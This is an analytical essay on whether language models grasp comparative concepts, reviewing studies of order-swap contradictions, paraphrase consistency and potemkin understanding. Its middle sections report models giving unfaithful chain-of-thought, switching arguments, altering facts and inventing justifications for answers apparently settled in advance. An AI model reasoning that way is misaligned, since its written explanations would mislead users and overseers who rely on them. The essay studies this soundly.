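The first two rows come from the same model at the same point in training, and both prompts use the word "larger". The model contradicts itself almost three times as often about universities as about countries. A model without the concept "larger" should do badly on both, so the difference probably comes from what this model learned about countries and universities.

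The last two rows show why the contradiction rate is a poor guide. The model contradicts itself more often about box office than about founding years, yet its consistent answers about box office are right three times as often as they are wrong. Its consistent answers about founding years are split almost evenly between right and wrong, as they would be if it lacked the dates.

Lehmann and colleagues found signs of both understanding and pattern matching in every model they tested, so it is a mistake to treat the two as alternatives. A verdict on a whole model leaves out important facts, such as which comparisons it gets right, which cues can mislead it, and how far apart the values have to be before its knowledge outweighs those cues. A critic can still say that a model so easily misled by the order of two names doesn't fully grasp "longer". That is reasonable if concepts are abilities that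 come in degrees, but a critic who says this can no longer claim that the model only matches patterns.

### Other wordings and written-out reasoning

The appendix to *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* reports that accuracy dropped on questions with "smaller", though less so in larger models. It also reports that models usually made the same choice across three templates that ask for the same thing in different words, such as "Which river is longer?" and "Which river extends further?". Larger models did so more often. This agreement is weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that always names the first river would show it too.

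The researchers let the three Qwen3 models reason in writing for up to 1,024 tokens before answering. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and internal consistency rose by almost the same amount. The effects of order, fame and word association became negligible in the two larger models, while order remained decisive in the smallest. Since reasoning made the choices follow the models' own figures more closely, the original failure must have been partly a failure to use knowledge the models already had.

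Consistency still fell well short of 100%, partly because the written reasoning sometimes justified a choice the model seemed to have made already, and partly because it sometimes contained different figures from those the model gave when asked separately. For example, Qwen3-32B had separately given lengths of 120 km for the Breg river and 76 km for the Krka, which are actually 49 km and 73 km long. When asked which was shorter, it gave about 30 km for the Breg and about 70 km for the Krka, and correctly chose the Breg. The study counts this correct answer as inconsistent because it conflicts with the wrong lengths the model gave separately.

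### What a stated figure can show

The river example shows a limit of the whole method. A figure that a model states is another output, so wording can affect it just as it affects a choice, and it may not be the figure the model uses when it compares. Smaller models in particular gave quite different figures for the three wordings of the same question. Finding out whether a model uses an internal quantity requires measurements inside the model, which this study did not attempt.

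A model can also put things in order without having figures for them. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) tested seven production models, including Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on how much political parties in Japan and South Korea emphasised various issues in their manifestos. When asked which of four parties emphasised an issue most, the models were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the best fixed answer. When asked to place one party on a four-level scale, they were right only 22.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% for always giving the most common level.

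Following the models' own stated levels would not have improved their choices. On the 36 comparisons where the levels identified one party, that party was the right one 52.8% of the time, and the direct choice was right 60.0% of the time. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Attia and Chudziak attribute the contrast with the rivers to how people write about the two subjects. People give river lengths as numbers, but they say that one party cares more about welfare than another without measuring it. A model may therefore learn "more" from comparisons alone, and its choices may conflict with its stated figures because it made those figures up.

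They also found that the way answers are extracted from replies can create contradictions. When each model ended its reply with a labelled answer, the party it named as highest matched its own levels 86.2% of the time. When software searched the prose for the answer instead, the match rate was 58.0%. Lehmann and colleagues reduced this risk by asking only for a name, and their software seldom failed to find one.

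Their results cover only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, but larger closed models also sometimes fail to use knowledge they have. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it in the context of the original Wikipedia passage, and as known if it could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written-out reasoning they couldn't recall 25% to 33%. With reasoning, the 13 models tested recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Even a frontier model's wrong answer to a reworded question is therefore often poor evidence that it never learned the fact. The study tested single facts rather than comparisons, so it doesn't show how often such models would choose the wrong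 river.

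## Opposite questions answered with written-out reasoning

Written reasoning made the Qwen3 models' choices between rivers follow their own figures more closely. The best models almost stop contradicting themselves when they reason before answering. Others still answer "yes" both to a question and to the same question with the order swapped, and give a plausible argument each time.

Arcuschin and colleagues measured how often this happens. They call the arguments in such cases unfaithful, meaning that the arguments don't reflect how the model reached its answer. The figures below are from the version of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Earlier drafts gave rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, but many of those cases probably came from ambiguous questions. After the researchers removed such questions more strictly, the range fell to between 0.04% and 13.5%.

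### Which pairs count

The test has 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions, and the two questions in each pair compare the same items in opposite order. The questions cover 29 properties, such as the release dates of films and the page counts of books. Eighteen of the properties are latitudes or longitudes and only two are areas, so few of the questions are about physical size. To make the questions hard, the researchers kept only items that ChatGPT-4o rated 5 or below out of 10 for fame. Models therefore probably get some answers wrong because they don't know the facts.

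One of the researchers read 300 pairs that had passed the filter for ambiguous questions and judged 2% of them still ambiguous.

Fifteen production models answered each question ten times at temperature 0.7, after reasoning step by step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet counts as three of the fifteen because the researchers ran it without extended thinking and with two different limits on the length of that thinking. They added Llama 3.1 70B as a baseline model, trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant.

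A pair counts as unfaithful only if it meets three conditions.

1. The model is right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other.
2. Across all questions with the same property and comparing word, its answers lean at least 5 points towards "yes" or "no", although each is correct half the time.
3. The question it does worse on is one where that lean favours the wrong answer.

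These conditions count only systematic contradictions that match a bias, while the plain contradiction rate counts all contradictions. A model that guessed every answer would contradict itself on half of all pairs, but almost none would count, because its answers would lean neither way. The pairs that do count set a minimum for the plain rate. If every reply is "yes" or "no", at least 15 of the 20 replies to a pair that meets the first condition are the same, so one reply drawn at random from each question will conflict at least half the time. GPT-4o-mini's plain contradiction rate must therefore be at least about 7%, and it could be far higher.

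| Model | Pairs that count | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 652 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 359 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 316 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (baseline) | 3.25% | 157 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 105 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 1.84% | 89 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25% | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 7 |
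| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% | 2 |

The exact rates depend on the cut-offs. With moderately looser or stricter cut-offs, GPT-4o-mini's rate ranges from 9.7% to 18.1%, but the ranking of the models stays the same.

Ambiguity can't explain the results at the top of the table, but it could explain those at the bottom. 2% of the 4,834 pairs is about 97, many more than the two, seven or 18 pairs counted for the best models. One example from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the longer limit compares the areas of Mérida in Venezuela and Pavlohrad in Ukraine. The Spanish Wikipedia lists Mérida's area as 27 square kilometres, and the English one lists it as 59.

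### The Ajay River and the Salar de Arizaro

The Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, at about 24° south. The Ajay River is in India, at about 23° north. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 times whether the river is south of the salt flat, and it correctly answered "no" 198 times. They also asked it 200 times whether the salt flat is south of the river, and it wrongly answered "no" 126 times.

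The model argued differently depending on how the question was worded. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it compared latitudes, noted that one place is in the Southern Hemisphere and the other in the Northern, and drew the right conclusion. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it objected in many replies that the two places are on different continents, too far apart for "south of" to mean anything.

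The objection has some basis, since someone who takes "south of" to mean "more or less due south of" could answer "no" to both questions without contradiction. But the model's reasoning included it for only one of the questions, so the two answers rest on different standards. To leave less room for this reading, the researchers ran 2,650 new pairs in which places compared by latitude had nearly the same longitude, and places compared by longitude had nearly the same latitude. Of these pairs, 9.06% still counted for GPT-4o-mini and 4.72% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but none did for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

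The numbers for the river and the salt flat are a poor fit for a model that can't tell north from south. If the replies other than "no" were all "yes", the model said "yes" to the true question 37% of the time and to the false one 1% of the time. Those rates give a sensitivity, d′, of about 2.0 and a strong lean towards "no". The imaginary model that was right 80% of the time had a lower d′, 1.68. If the replies are paired at random, 63% of the pairs conflict, 37% are right both times, and fewer than 1% are wrong both times. A model with no grasp of the direction would be right both times about as often as it was wrong both times.

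### Altered facts, switched arguments and flipped answers

Arcuschin and colleagues read 227 pairs by hand to find out how the arguments went wrong, then had a language model label every qualifying pair. Three patterns recur, and one pair can show several of them.

| Model | Altered facts | Switched arguments | Flipped answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 78% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67% | 45% | 68% |
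| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76% | 28% | 46% |
| QwQ-32B | 99% | 19% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 14% | 8% | 94% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro changed the page count it gave for one book when the question was reversed. When asked whether the fantasy novel *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves*, it gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages in seven of ten replies. When asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer, it gave *The Great Hunt* about 600 pages in all ten. It put *House of Leaves* at around 700 pages throughout and always answered "yes".

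**Switched arguments.** The continents example is one case. In another, when DeepSeek R1 was asked whether Carson City is north of Cape May County, it compared the city with the county's northernmost point. When asked whether the county is north of the city, it used the county's main latitude instead. It mostly answered "no" to both questions.

The model writes the same reasoning for both questions but fails to reverse the final "yes" or "no". This resembles the replies in which GPT-3 Davinci gave the wrong answer first and then explained the right one.

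The labels for altered facts are reasonably reliable, but people who had read the same pairs agreed with only about a third of the labels for switched arguments. In the typical model, 18% of the pairs that counted were labeled as having a switched argument and no altered fact. The researchers conclude that differences in recall can't explain those pairs, but many of them may not contain a switched argument, which weakens their argument.

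### Does the answer come before the argument?

The researchers favour the explanation that a model is biased towards "yes" or "no" on a given type of question and then writes reasoning to justify that answer. They call this implicit post-hoc rationalisation. They also mention the alternative that rewording the question changes which facts the model recalls, and that the answer genuinely follows from those facts.

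These can be hard to tell apart, as a case involving two Indian films shows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking answered "yes" in 25 of 25 replies when asked whether *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and in 23 of 25 when asked the reverse. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but it dated *Puratchikkaaran* before that in one set of replies and after it in the other. The model doesn't know when *Puratchikkaaran* came out. When asked for the date directly, it said so if extended thinking was off, and gave years from 1987 to 2013 if it was on.

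The two shares of "yes" answers add up to 192%. If the model had guessed the date without regard to the question, they would add up to 100%, because every date before 1999 makes one answer "yes" and every later date makes the other "yes". So ignorance alone doesn't explain the result, and the question influenced the date. The model may have settled on "yes" and supplied a date to match, or the words "released later" next to an unfamiliar title may have suggested a late date.

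Another case looks more like simple recall. When GPT-4o had to say whether Zhao E died before the Italian cardinal Bernard degli Uberti, it described her in all ten replies as a figure from the Han dynasty. With the names swapped, it turned her into a poet of the Song dynasty, about a thousand years later, in six of ten. Yet seven of those ten replies reached the right answer, so the change of identity mostly didn't serve a preferred conclusion. (The gap between ten and seven right answers is too small for this pair to count in the final tally.)

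The paper's probing experiment is relevant but inconclusive. A probe used only Llama 3.3 70B's activations from before it began to reason to predict how often the model would say "yes" to each type of question. It accounted for 67% of the variation between types, on properties it hadn't seen in training, but this was the best result from many layers and positions in one model. The recall explanation would also predict this result, since a question that suggests late dates does so before any reasoning starts. And predicting a tendency across a type of question doesn't show that the model had already settled on an answer to a particular one.

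Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, come closer to testing individual answers. They trained probes on five small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, to predict each final answer before the reasoning began. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored above 0.9 on nearly all sets of questions about anachronisms, sport and social behaviour. On logic problems, where written reasoning helped most, the probes scored 0.69 to 0.88.

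The researchers then pushed the activations towards the other answer while the model was writing. Answers flipped more often than after equally large pushes in unrelated directions, and the arguments changed in familiar ways. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a false sentence about him seem plausible. Other replies stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. So a tendency towards an answer can make a model invent a fact to support it. But the push continued through the final answer, so it may have affected that word directly. The push rarely worked on the one reasoning model they tried.

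Reasoning models may also decide before they write out their reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict before the reasoning began whether a model would call an outside tool. Intervening on that decision inside the model changed it in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. Arithmetic seems to be different. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), small Qwen 2.5 models had to answer a school maths problem after each step of reasoning. They seldom had the answer early on, and got closer as they worked through more steps. Comparing two dates is probably more like the sports questions than the arithmetic, because a model can attempt it in one step.

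### Temperature, an "N/A" option and longer thinking

GPT-4o-mini's contradiction rate was 13.1% at temperature 0.3, 13.7% at 0.7 and 12.7% at 1.0, and the same types of question produced contradictions each time, so random sampling isn't the cause of the ones that matter. Training as an assistant isn't the only source of the bias either, because the Llama baseline without that training had a higher rate than the assistant-trained Llama 3.3 70B (2.09%).

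Missing facts matter much more. The original prompt stated that the question had a clear yes or no answer, which is a problem when the model lacks the relevant facts. When the researchers dropped the word "clear" and allowed "N/A", the rate changed as follows.

| Model | "Yes" or "no" only | "N/A" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 1.03% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 4.76% |
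| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 12.81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 1.84% | 2.01% |

Having to choose an answer seems to have caused nearly all of ChatGPT-4o's contradictions but hardly any of GPT-4o-mini's, though a model can also lack a fact without detecting that it does.

The effect of longer thinking also suggests that the model lacked facts. Raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens increased the number of pairs that count from 2 to 12. The model declined to answer at least once on 27.1% of questions with the lower limit, but on only 6.5% with the higher one. For some questions, it used the higher limit to keep reasoning until it had made up grounds for an answer. About 80% of the pairs that counted with the higher limit involved questions it had sometimes declined with the lower one.

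### What the arguments show about the concept

The remaining explanation is that the model lacks the concept and only imitates the form of a comparison. The evidence against this is the model's written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the latitudes of the Ajay River and the Salar de Arizaro and correctly inferred that the river isn't south of the Salar. Getting one of the two questions right wouldn't be evidence by itself, because a model that always says "no" also gets one right.

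Even in the bad arguments, the comparison is often correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro said that each of two Californian ZIP codes is west of the other. In some replies it assumed that the codes rise from west to east, and in others from east to west. These premises conflict, but each conclusion follows from its premise. The replies about films and novels show the same pattern. To defend "yes" both times, a model has to claim that *The Great Hunt* is longer than 700 pages in one reply and shorter in the other, and a system with no grasp of direction would often pick a number on the wrong side of 700. Both leading explanations therefore seem to require some grasp of the relation. A model that starts with the answer needs it to find a supporting fact, and a model that starts with the fact needs it to draw the conclusion.

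A critic can reply that sentences like "1999 comes before 2013, so the second film is later" are common enough for the model to copy. Copying would explain a few correct comparisons, but it's hard to believe that it explains correct comparisons of new pairs across 29 properties. The flipped answers and the continent questions support the critic better, because there the model either doesn't stick to its own conclusion or has no stable rule for when "south of" applies. If concepts are abilities that come in degrees, those are real shortcomings. But people do something similar when they change their standards to suit a conclusion, and we don't conclude that they don't know what "south" means.

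The study doesn't reliably measure how often the comparison itself went wrong, because such errors would fall mostly under "other", a label on which people and the labelling model hardly agreed.

Written reasoning is therefore better evidence that a model *can* make an inference than that it *did* make it to reach its answer. If a model writes a correct comparison to defend an answer it has already settled on, the comparison is weak evidence that the model meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. But it is strong evidence against the narrower claim that the model lacks the concept.

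### Newer models

The newest models in the study date from 2025, and a search in October 2026 found no repeat of the order-swap test on newer models. The nearest thing to a follow-up is *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which uses software to look for odd behaviour in a model's replies to ordinary prompts, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In reasoning models, it found many cases where the cause was not easy to predict from the visible reasoning, including some where that reasoning was unfaithful.

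In one of their cases, Gemma-3-27B, answering without extended reasoning, had to explain a function that picks a random number, with inputs called "max" and "min". It misstated the range of results in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone, it misstated the range in one of 30. The model could evidently work out the range, but the familiar names led it to an answer that didn't match the formula.

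## Consistency tests on other facts and concepts

Wording affects models' answers about trivia, school maths and scientific claims, as well as comparisons. Some researchers take unstable answers as proof that a model lacks understanding, while others take a right answer to any one of several wordings as proof that it has the knowledge. Both inferences require an estimate of what guessing would produce.

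### Unstable answers about cause and effect

Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, asked seven models whether each of a set of sentences from medical abstracts stated a direct cause, a hedged cause (as in "may influence"), a correlation, or no relationship. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote five paraphrases of each sentence, which made 18,366 sentences in all. The seven models have between 1.4 and 12 billion parameters and ran at temperature zero.

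The models chose the right label between 17.5% and 32.8% of the time, while guessing would score 25%. Even the best model did worse than always answering "no relationship", which would be right about 42% of the time.

The researchers also compared the probabilities each model gave the four labels across versions of the same sentence. The average correlation was below 0.2 for every model except Qwen-7B. The researchers concluded that the models treat equivalent sentences as unrelated inputs, "confirming they lack robust causal understanding".

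The low correlations add little evidence beyond the low accuracy. The Pythia and GPT-J models gave all four labels nearly equal probabilities, with the highest usually between 0.30 and 0.35. Tiny changes can reorder probabilities that close, so the correlation is likely to be low whatever the model understands. Qwen-7B had a correlation above 0.7 and was usually more than 95% confident, but it was right only a third of the time, so its stability wasn't a sign of understanding either.

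Another result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model treats paraphrases as unrelated inputs. On 60% to 75% of questions, depending on the model, the answers were consistent across paraphrases but mostly wrong. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues suggest that these sentences are ambiguous. Guessing can't explain the consistency, because a model that guessed among four labels would give the same one to at least five of six wordings less than 2% of the time. A fixed preference for one label or a consistent misreading of what the labels mean could explain it.

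The paper lists as a limitation that the models may have learned causal patterns but been unable to apply them. This is a real possibility, since Hu and Frank found that task demands generally hide more of the ability of smaller models than of larger ones. The study shows that these seven models could not do this labelling task, but not that they had no concept of cause.

### One right answer among many

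Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, interpret instability much more favourably. They tested 13 models on four datasets: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the questions. The researchers discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, and used two automatic checks to remove those that changed its meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with these checks 92% to 98% of the time. The models answered without random sampling.

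Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, even though many individual answers changed. Qwen3-1.7B got 16.9% of the TruthfulQA questions right both in their original wording and when each question was scored by the most common result across wordings. The two results differed on 23% of the questions, but gains on some offset losses on others. Memorised test questions can't fully explain these changes, since a model that had memorised the original wording shouldn't do better on a paraphrase.

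Some of the instability has little to do with knowledge. Replies on the two factual datasets were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Qwen3-1.7B's grade changed with the wording on 47% of SimpleQA questions, but it answered at least one paraphrase correctly on only 2.4% of them. Nearly all of its variation was between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer.

Faghih and colleagues argue that a correct answer to even one paraphrase is strong evidence of knowledge, because open questions have so many possible answers that a lucky guess is very unlikely. Their results allow a check on this, since lucky guesses must be rare if a very weak model rarely gives the right answer to any wording.

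| Model and dataset | Right on the original | Right on at least one paraphrase | Right on every paraphrase | Original wrong, but at least one paraphrase right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 49.2% | 25.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with reasoning, SimpleQA | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 21.3% | 35.3% | 8.9% | 21.6% |

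The last column gives a percentage of the questions that the model got wrong in their original wording.

The argument holds up well on SimpleQA. The small model attempted about 60% of the questions and almost never found the right answer, whereas GPT-4.1 found it for a fifth of the questions it had first missed. Some of GPT-4.1's successes may still be informed guesses, since a model that knows roughly when an event happened has far fewer years to choose from.

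The argument is much weaker on TruthfulQA, because the small model also recovered more than a fifth of its misses. Many of these questions have only a few plausible answers, so a model with several attempts will often guess the right one. A GSM8K question had about eight paraphrases on average. With eight independent attempts, a model that guesses correctly 1% of the time has an 8% chance of being right at least once. That chance rises to 57% if each guess has a 10% chance of being right, and to 99.6% if each has a 50% chance.

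Each paper's inference gives implausible results on the other paper's data. In the study of causal sentences, a model that guessed at random among four labels would be right on at least one of six wordings 82% of the time, so a test that requires only one success would credit it with understanding most of the sentences. Inferring a missing concept from inconsistent answers would imply that GPT-4.1 lacks arithmetic, because its results varied between wordings on 15% of GSM8K problems, even though it was right on 94% of the problems in their original wording.

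Requiring a right answer to every paraphrase rules out lucky guesses but also penalises occasional slips. A model that knows a fact and answers each wording correctly 95% of the time, independently, will get all eight right only 66% of the time. Adding paraphrases can't lower the score for getting at least one right or raise the score for getting all of them right, so the gap between the two scores partly depends on the number of paraphrases.

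A fairer test would compare how often each answer comes up. If a model knows a fact but sometimes fails to retrieve it, the right answer should be more common than any particular wrong one. The paper doesn't report this comparison for facts, but it does report how often most wordings gave a correct answer. Of the SimpleQA questions GPT-4.1 had first missed, it answered 20.4% correctly in at least one wording, but only 7.2% in most wordings. So for most of the questions it got right at least once, the right answer appeared in only a minority of wordings. The model may have known those facts, but the evidence is much weaker than for facts it gave most of the time.

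Faghih and colleagues also had seven models write their own paraphrases before answering SimpleQA questions, and six of them gave more correct answers. They suggest that paraphrasing helps a model retrieve what it knows. For GPT-3.5, the share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but the share of incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%, so it had mainly become more willing to answer. GPT-4.1 supports the claim better, since its accuracy on attempted questions rose slightly, from 44% to 45%.

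### Knowing a name and acting on it

Researchers can also show that knowledge is missing by looking for failure in every wording. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) used this criterion in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, with models that act as household robots in a text-based simulation. A typical instruction is to put a book in a "sidetable". The researchers reworded 226 such instructions in 29 ways, for example by asking the model to put a novel on the end table.

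Renaming objects caused most of the drop in success. GiGPO-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model named for its training method, succeeded 89.2% of the time when the instruction used the simulation's own names and 12.1% of the time when it used synonyms. Mistral-Small-3, a larger model that wasn't trained on these tasks, fell from 76.5% to 44.2%.

To test whether the models knew the synonyms, the researchers listed all 82 kinds of object in the simulation and asked which one a phrase such as "end table" meant. They used 111 phrases and five question templates. The 7-billion-parameter models were right nearly 80% of the time, and training for the household tasks had barely changed this score. These models answered wrongly in all five templates for only a small fraction of the phrases, most of which were odd expressions such as "range eye" for a stove burner.

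This criterion counts a model as ignorant only if it fails in all five templates, so a single lucky guess is enough to avoid that label, as with the criterion for trivia. A model choosing at random among 82 objects would succeed at least once in five tries only 6% of the time. But a model that could narrow a phrase down to four pieces of furniture and then guess would succeed at least once 76% of the time, and so would usually not count as ignorant. The average accuracy of nearly 80% is better evidence that the models knew the words.

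The models' behaviour suggests that the failure occurs after they see the target, when they have to pick it up. Trained models that had seen the target picked it up over 90% of the time when the task used its original name, but only 20% to 56% of the time when it used a synonym. Their hesitation is partly reasonable, because a model that has to fetch a novel and has seen only a "book" might still find something labelled "novel" in an unopened drawer.

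Kim and colleagues then added a program that replaced the synonym with the name of the closest match among the objects seen so far, once a better match seemed unlikely to turn up. GiGPO-7B's success with synonyms rose from 12.1% to 57.6%, although the model itself was unchanged. Much of the failure therefore came from not connecting the user's word with the object in the scene. A critic who thinks of concepts as abilities can reasonably count that connection as part of having the concept "book". On that view, the models had part of the ability, since they could sort the word correctly but often couldn't act on it.

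### Earlier answers in the same conversation

In most of these tests, each question is asked in a separate conversation. If two questions share a conversation, the first answer can change the second. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured this effect in 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It used six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 subjects, which gave 3,600 ordered pairs of questions. The questions about chess, for example, included whether it is a sport and whether it is physically demanding.

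Armstrong wrote the model's first answer in two versions of a conversation, "Yes" in one and "No" in the other, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the next question. The versions differed by a single token, so that token must have caused any difference in the probabilities. The first answer affected the second in all 22 models. Sometimes it made the same answer more likely and sometimes the opposite one, depending partly on how the two questions were related.

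Some of this influence is sensible, since someone who has just said that chess is a sport has a reason to call it physically demanding. But the models had not chosen their first answers, and changing only the opening instructions reversed how one model used its earlier answer. Agreement within a conversation may therefore mean only that the model is following the earlier text.

This complicates the suggestion that putting both size questions in one conversation can help a model with no stable belief. Armstrong did not test order swaps. In those, an earlier "yes" could create contradictions by making another "yes" more likely. Or the model could keep its second answer compatible with its first, which would remove the contradictions even if the first answer was false. To tell whether a model knows the answer or is only deferring to what was said earlier, a tester could plant the false answer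 first. A model that knows that pianos are bigger than suitcases should contradict it at least sometimes.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can train models to give stable answers, which raises the question of whether stability is still evidence of a concept after such training. Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced ParaRel, an early test of factual consistency, in their 2021 paper *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. It contains 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns for 38 relations, such as that between a person and their birthplace. They found that the models of the time had poor consistency and that further training could improve it.

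Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a model to write paraphrases that make other models fail. It earned a reward when its paraphrase led to a wrong answer and another model judged that the paraphrase kept the question's meaning. The researchers then tested models only on questions those models had answered correctly in the original wording. The table gives the results for one dataset of simple factual questions. The last column is calculated from the first, assuming that each paraphrase fails independently.

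| Model | Failed on a single paraphrase | Failed on at least one of five | Expected for five if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 86.7% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 51.4% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 41% |

Qwen2.5-3B and DeepSeek-V3 fail equally often when tested on one paraphrase, but their failures are spread differently across questions. DeepSeek-V3 gets about half of the questions right in all five wordings and must fail repeatedly on many of the others, while Qwen2.5-3B has some trouble with almost every question. A single contradiction rate would not show this difference, which matters for deciding whether a model lacks particular facts or uses all of its facts unreliably.

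These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary users. The paraphrasing model learned to cause failures, and one way to do that was to change a question's meaning without the judge detecting it. Some of the original right answers must also have been lucky, and in those cases the model didn't know the answer to begin with. Even so, GPT-5's results show that a strong model's right answer to one wording doesn't guarantee a right answer to the next.

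Yu and colleagues report that a small amount of further training on such paraphrases made models more accurate when questions were reworded. Whether this adds understanding depends on whether the models learned separate answers to more wordings or learned to retrieve the same fact from different wordings. Better accuracy on new wordings of facts that were not in the training would be evidence for retrieval. It would still not show that the models had gained a concept, because better retrieval improves how they use what they had already learned.

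Training that rewards only agreement is even less informative, since a model can earn the reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. A better check for size would be to train a model on order swaps and then test it on inferences it had not practised, such as chains of three objects or an invented object with a stated width. If the model improved only on order swaps, the training would have removed the contradictions that critics point to without changing its grasp of size.

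The household models are evidence that consistency and knowledge can change separately. Training made them much better at following the fixed instructions but little better at acting on synonyms, while their knowledge of synonyms barely changed. If training can make behaviour depend on exact wording without removing knowledge, it can presumably also reduce that dependence without adding knowledge.

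### Related questions and other languages

Two older kinds of test go beyond paraphrase. In *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency* (2022), Pritish Sahu and colleagues asked whether a model that says mountains are tall also gives fitting answers to related questions about mountains. They took background facts from a database of common knowledge and measured how well a model's answers about them predicted its answer to the main question. Larger models scored higher, but popular models did not always score well. This method comes closer to testing a concept than paraphrasing does, because it covers several things that someone who knows about mountains should know. The results are also harder to interpret, because a person can know what a mountain is and still be wrong about much of the background.

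In *Separating Form and Meaning* (2023), Xenia Ohmer, Elia Bruni and Dieuwke Hupkes had ChatGPT translate questions and checked whether its answers agreed across three languages. They called the approach multisense consistency, after the philosopher Gottlob Frege's point that different expressions can present the same thing in different ways. ChatGPT's answers often depended on the language, and they concluded that its understanding did too. Because the model made the translations, a human translator's mistakes can't explain a mismatch. But weaker skill in one language could, just as a person who has a concept may still reason badly with it in a language they barely speak.

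### Keystones and potemkins

The tests so far compare a model's answers to questions with the same or related content. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues instead compare a model's ability to define a concept with its ability to use it. They argue that a teacher can't check every possible use of a concept, so a short exam works only because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways.

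They make this precise by treating a concept as a function that sorts examples. The correct function, *f\**, returns 1 for any example *x* that belongs to the concept and 0 for any that doesn't. Someone who misunderstands the concept has a different function, *f*, which gives the wrong result for at least one example. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions such that any human who answers all of them correctly must have the function *f\**.

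A simplified case shows why this may fail for a model. Suppose people misunderstand "bigger" in only two ways, as "taller" or as "heavier". People who think it means "taller" will wrongly answer "no" to "Is a refrigerator bigger than a ladder?" if the ladder is taller, and people who think it means "heavier" will wrongly answer "no" to "Is a balloon bigger than a brick?" The two questions are therefore a keystone set for people. A model that treats the thing with the longer name as bigger correctly answers "yes" to both, but then says that a suitcase is bigger than a piano. That last answer is a potemkin, a wrong use of a concept by a model that has passed a test which would prove understanding in people. The name comes from the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

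The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, generate new ones, and edit existing text to fit a requirement. The potemkin rate is how often a model failed at these tasks after giving a correct definition.

| Task | Potemkin rate |
|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 |
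| Generating examples | 0.40 |
| Editing examples | 0.40 |

The potemkin rate for classifying looks the worst because it is scaled so that 1 means chance. Guessing between two possible answers gives an error rate of 50%, so a potemkin rate of 0.55 means that the models were wrong about 27.5% of the time. That is far too often for someone who has mastered the concept, but far less often than if the models were guessing.

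The results for generating examples need a different comparison, because a system that knew nothing about a concept would almost never write a good example by luck. The models failed at a rate of 0.40, so they succeeded about 60% of the time. As with SimpleQA, that many successes are strong evidence that the models had much of the relevant ability.

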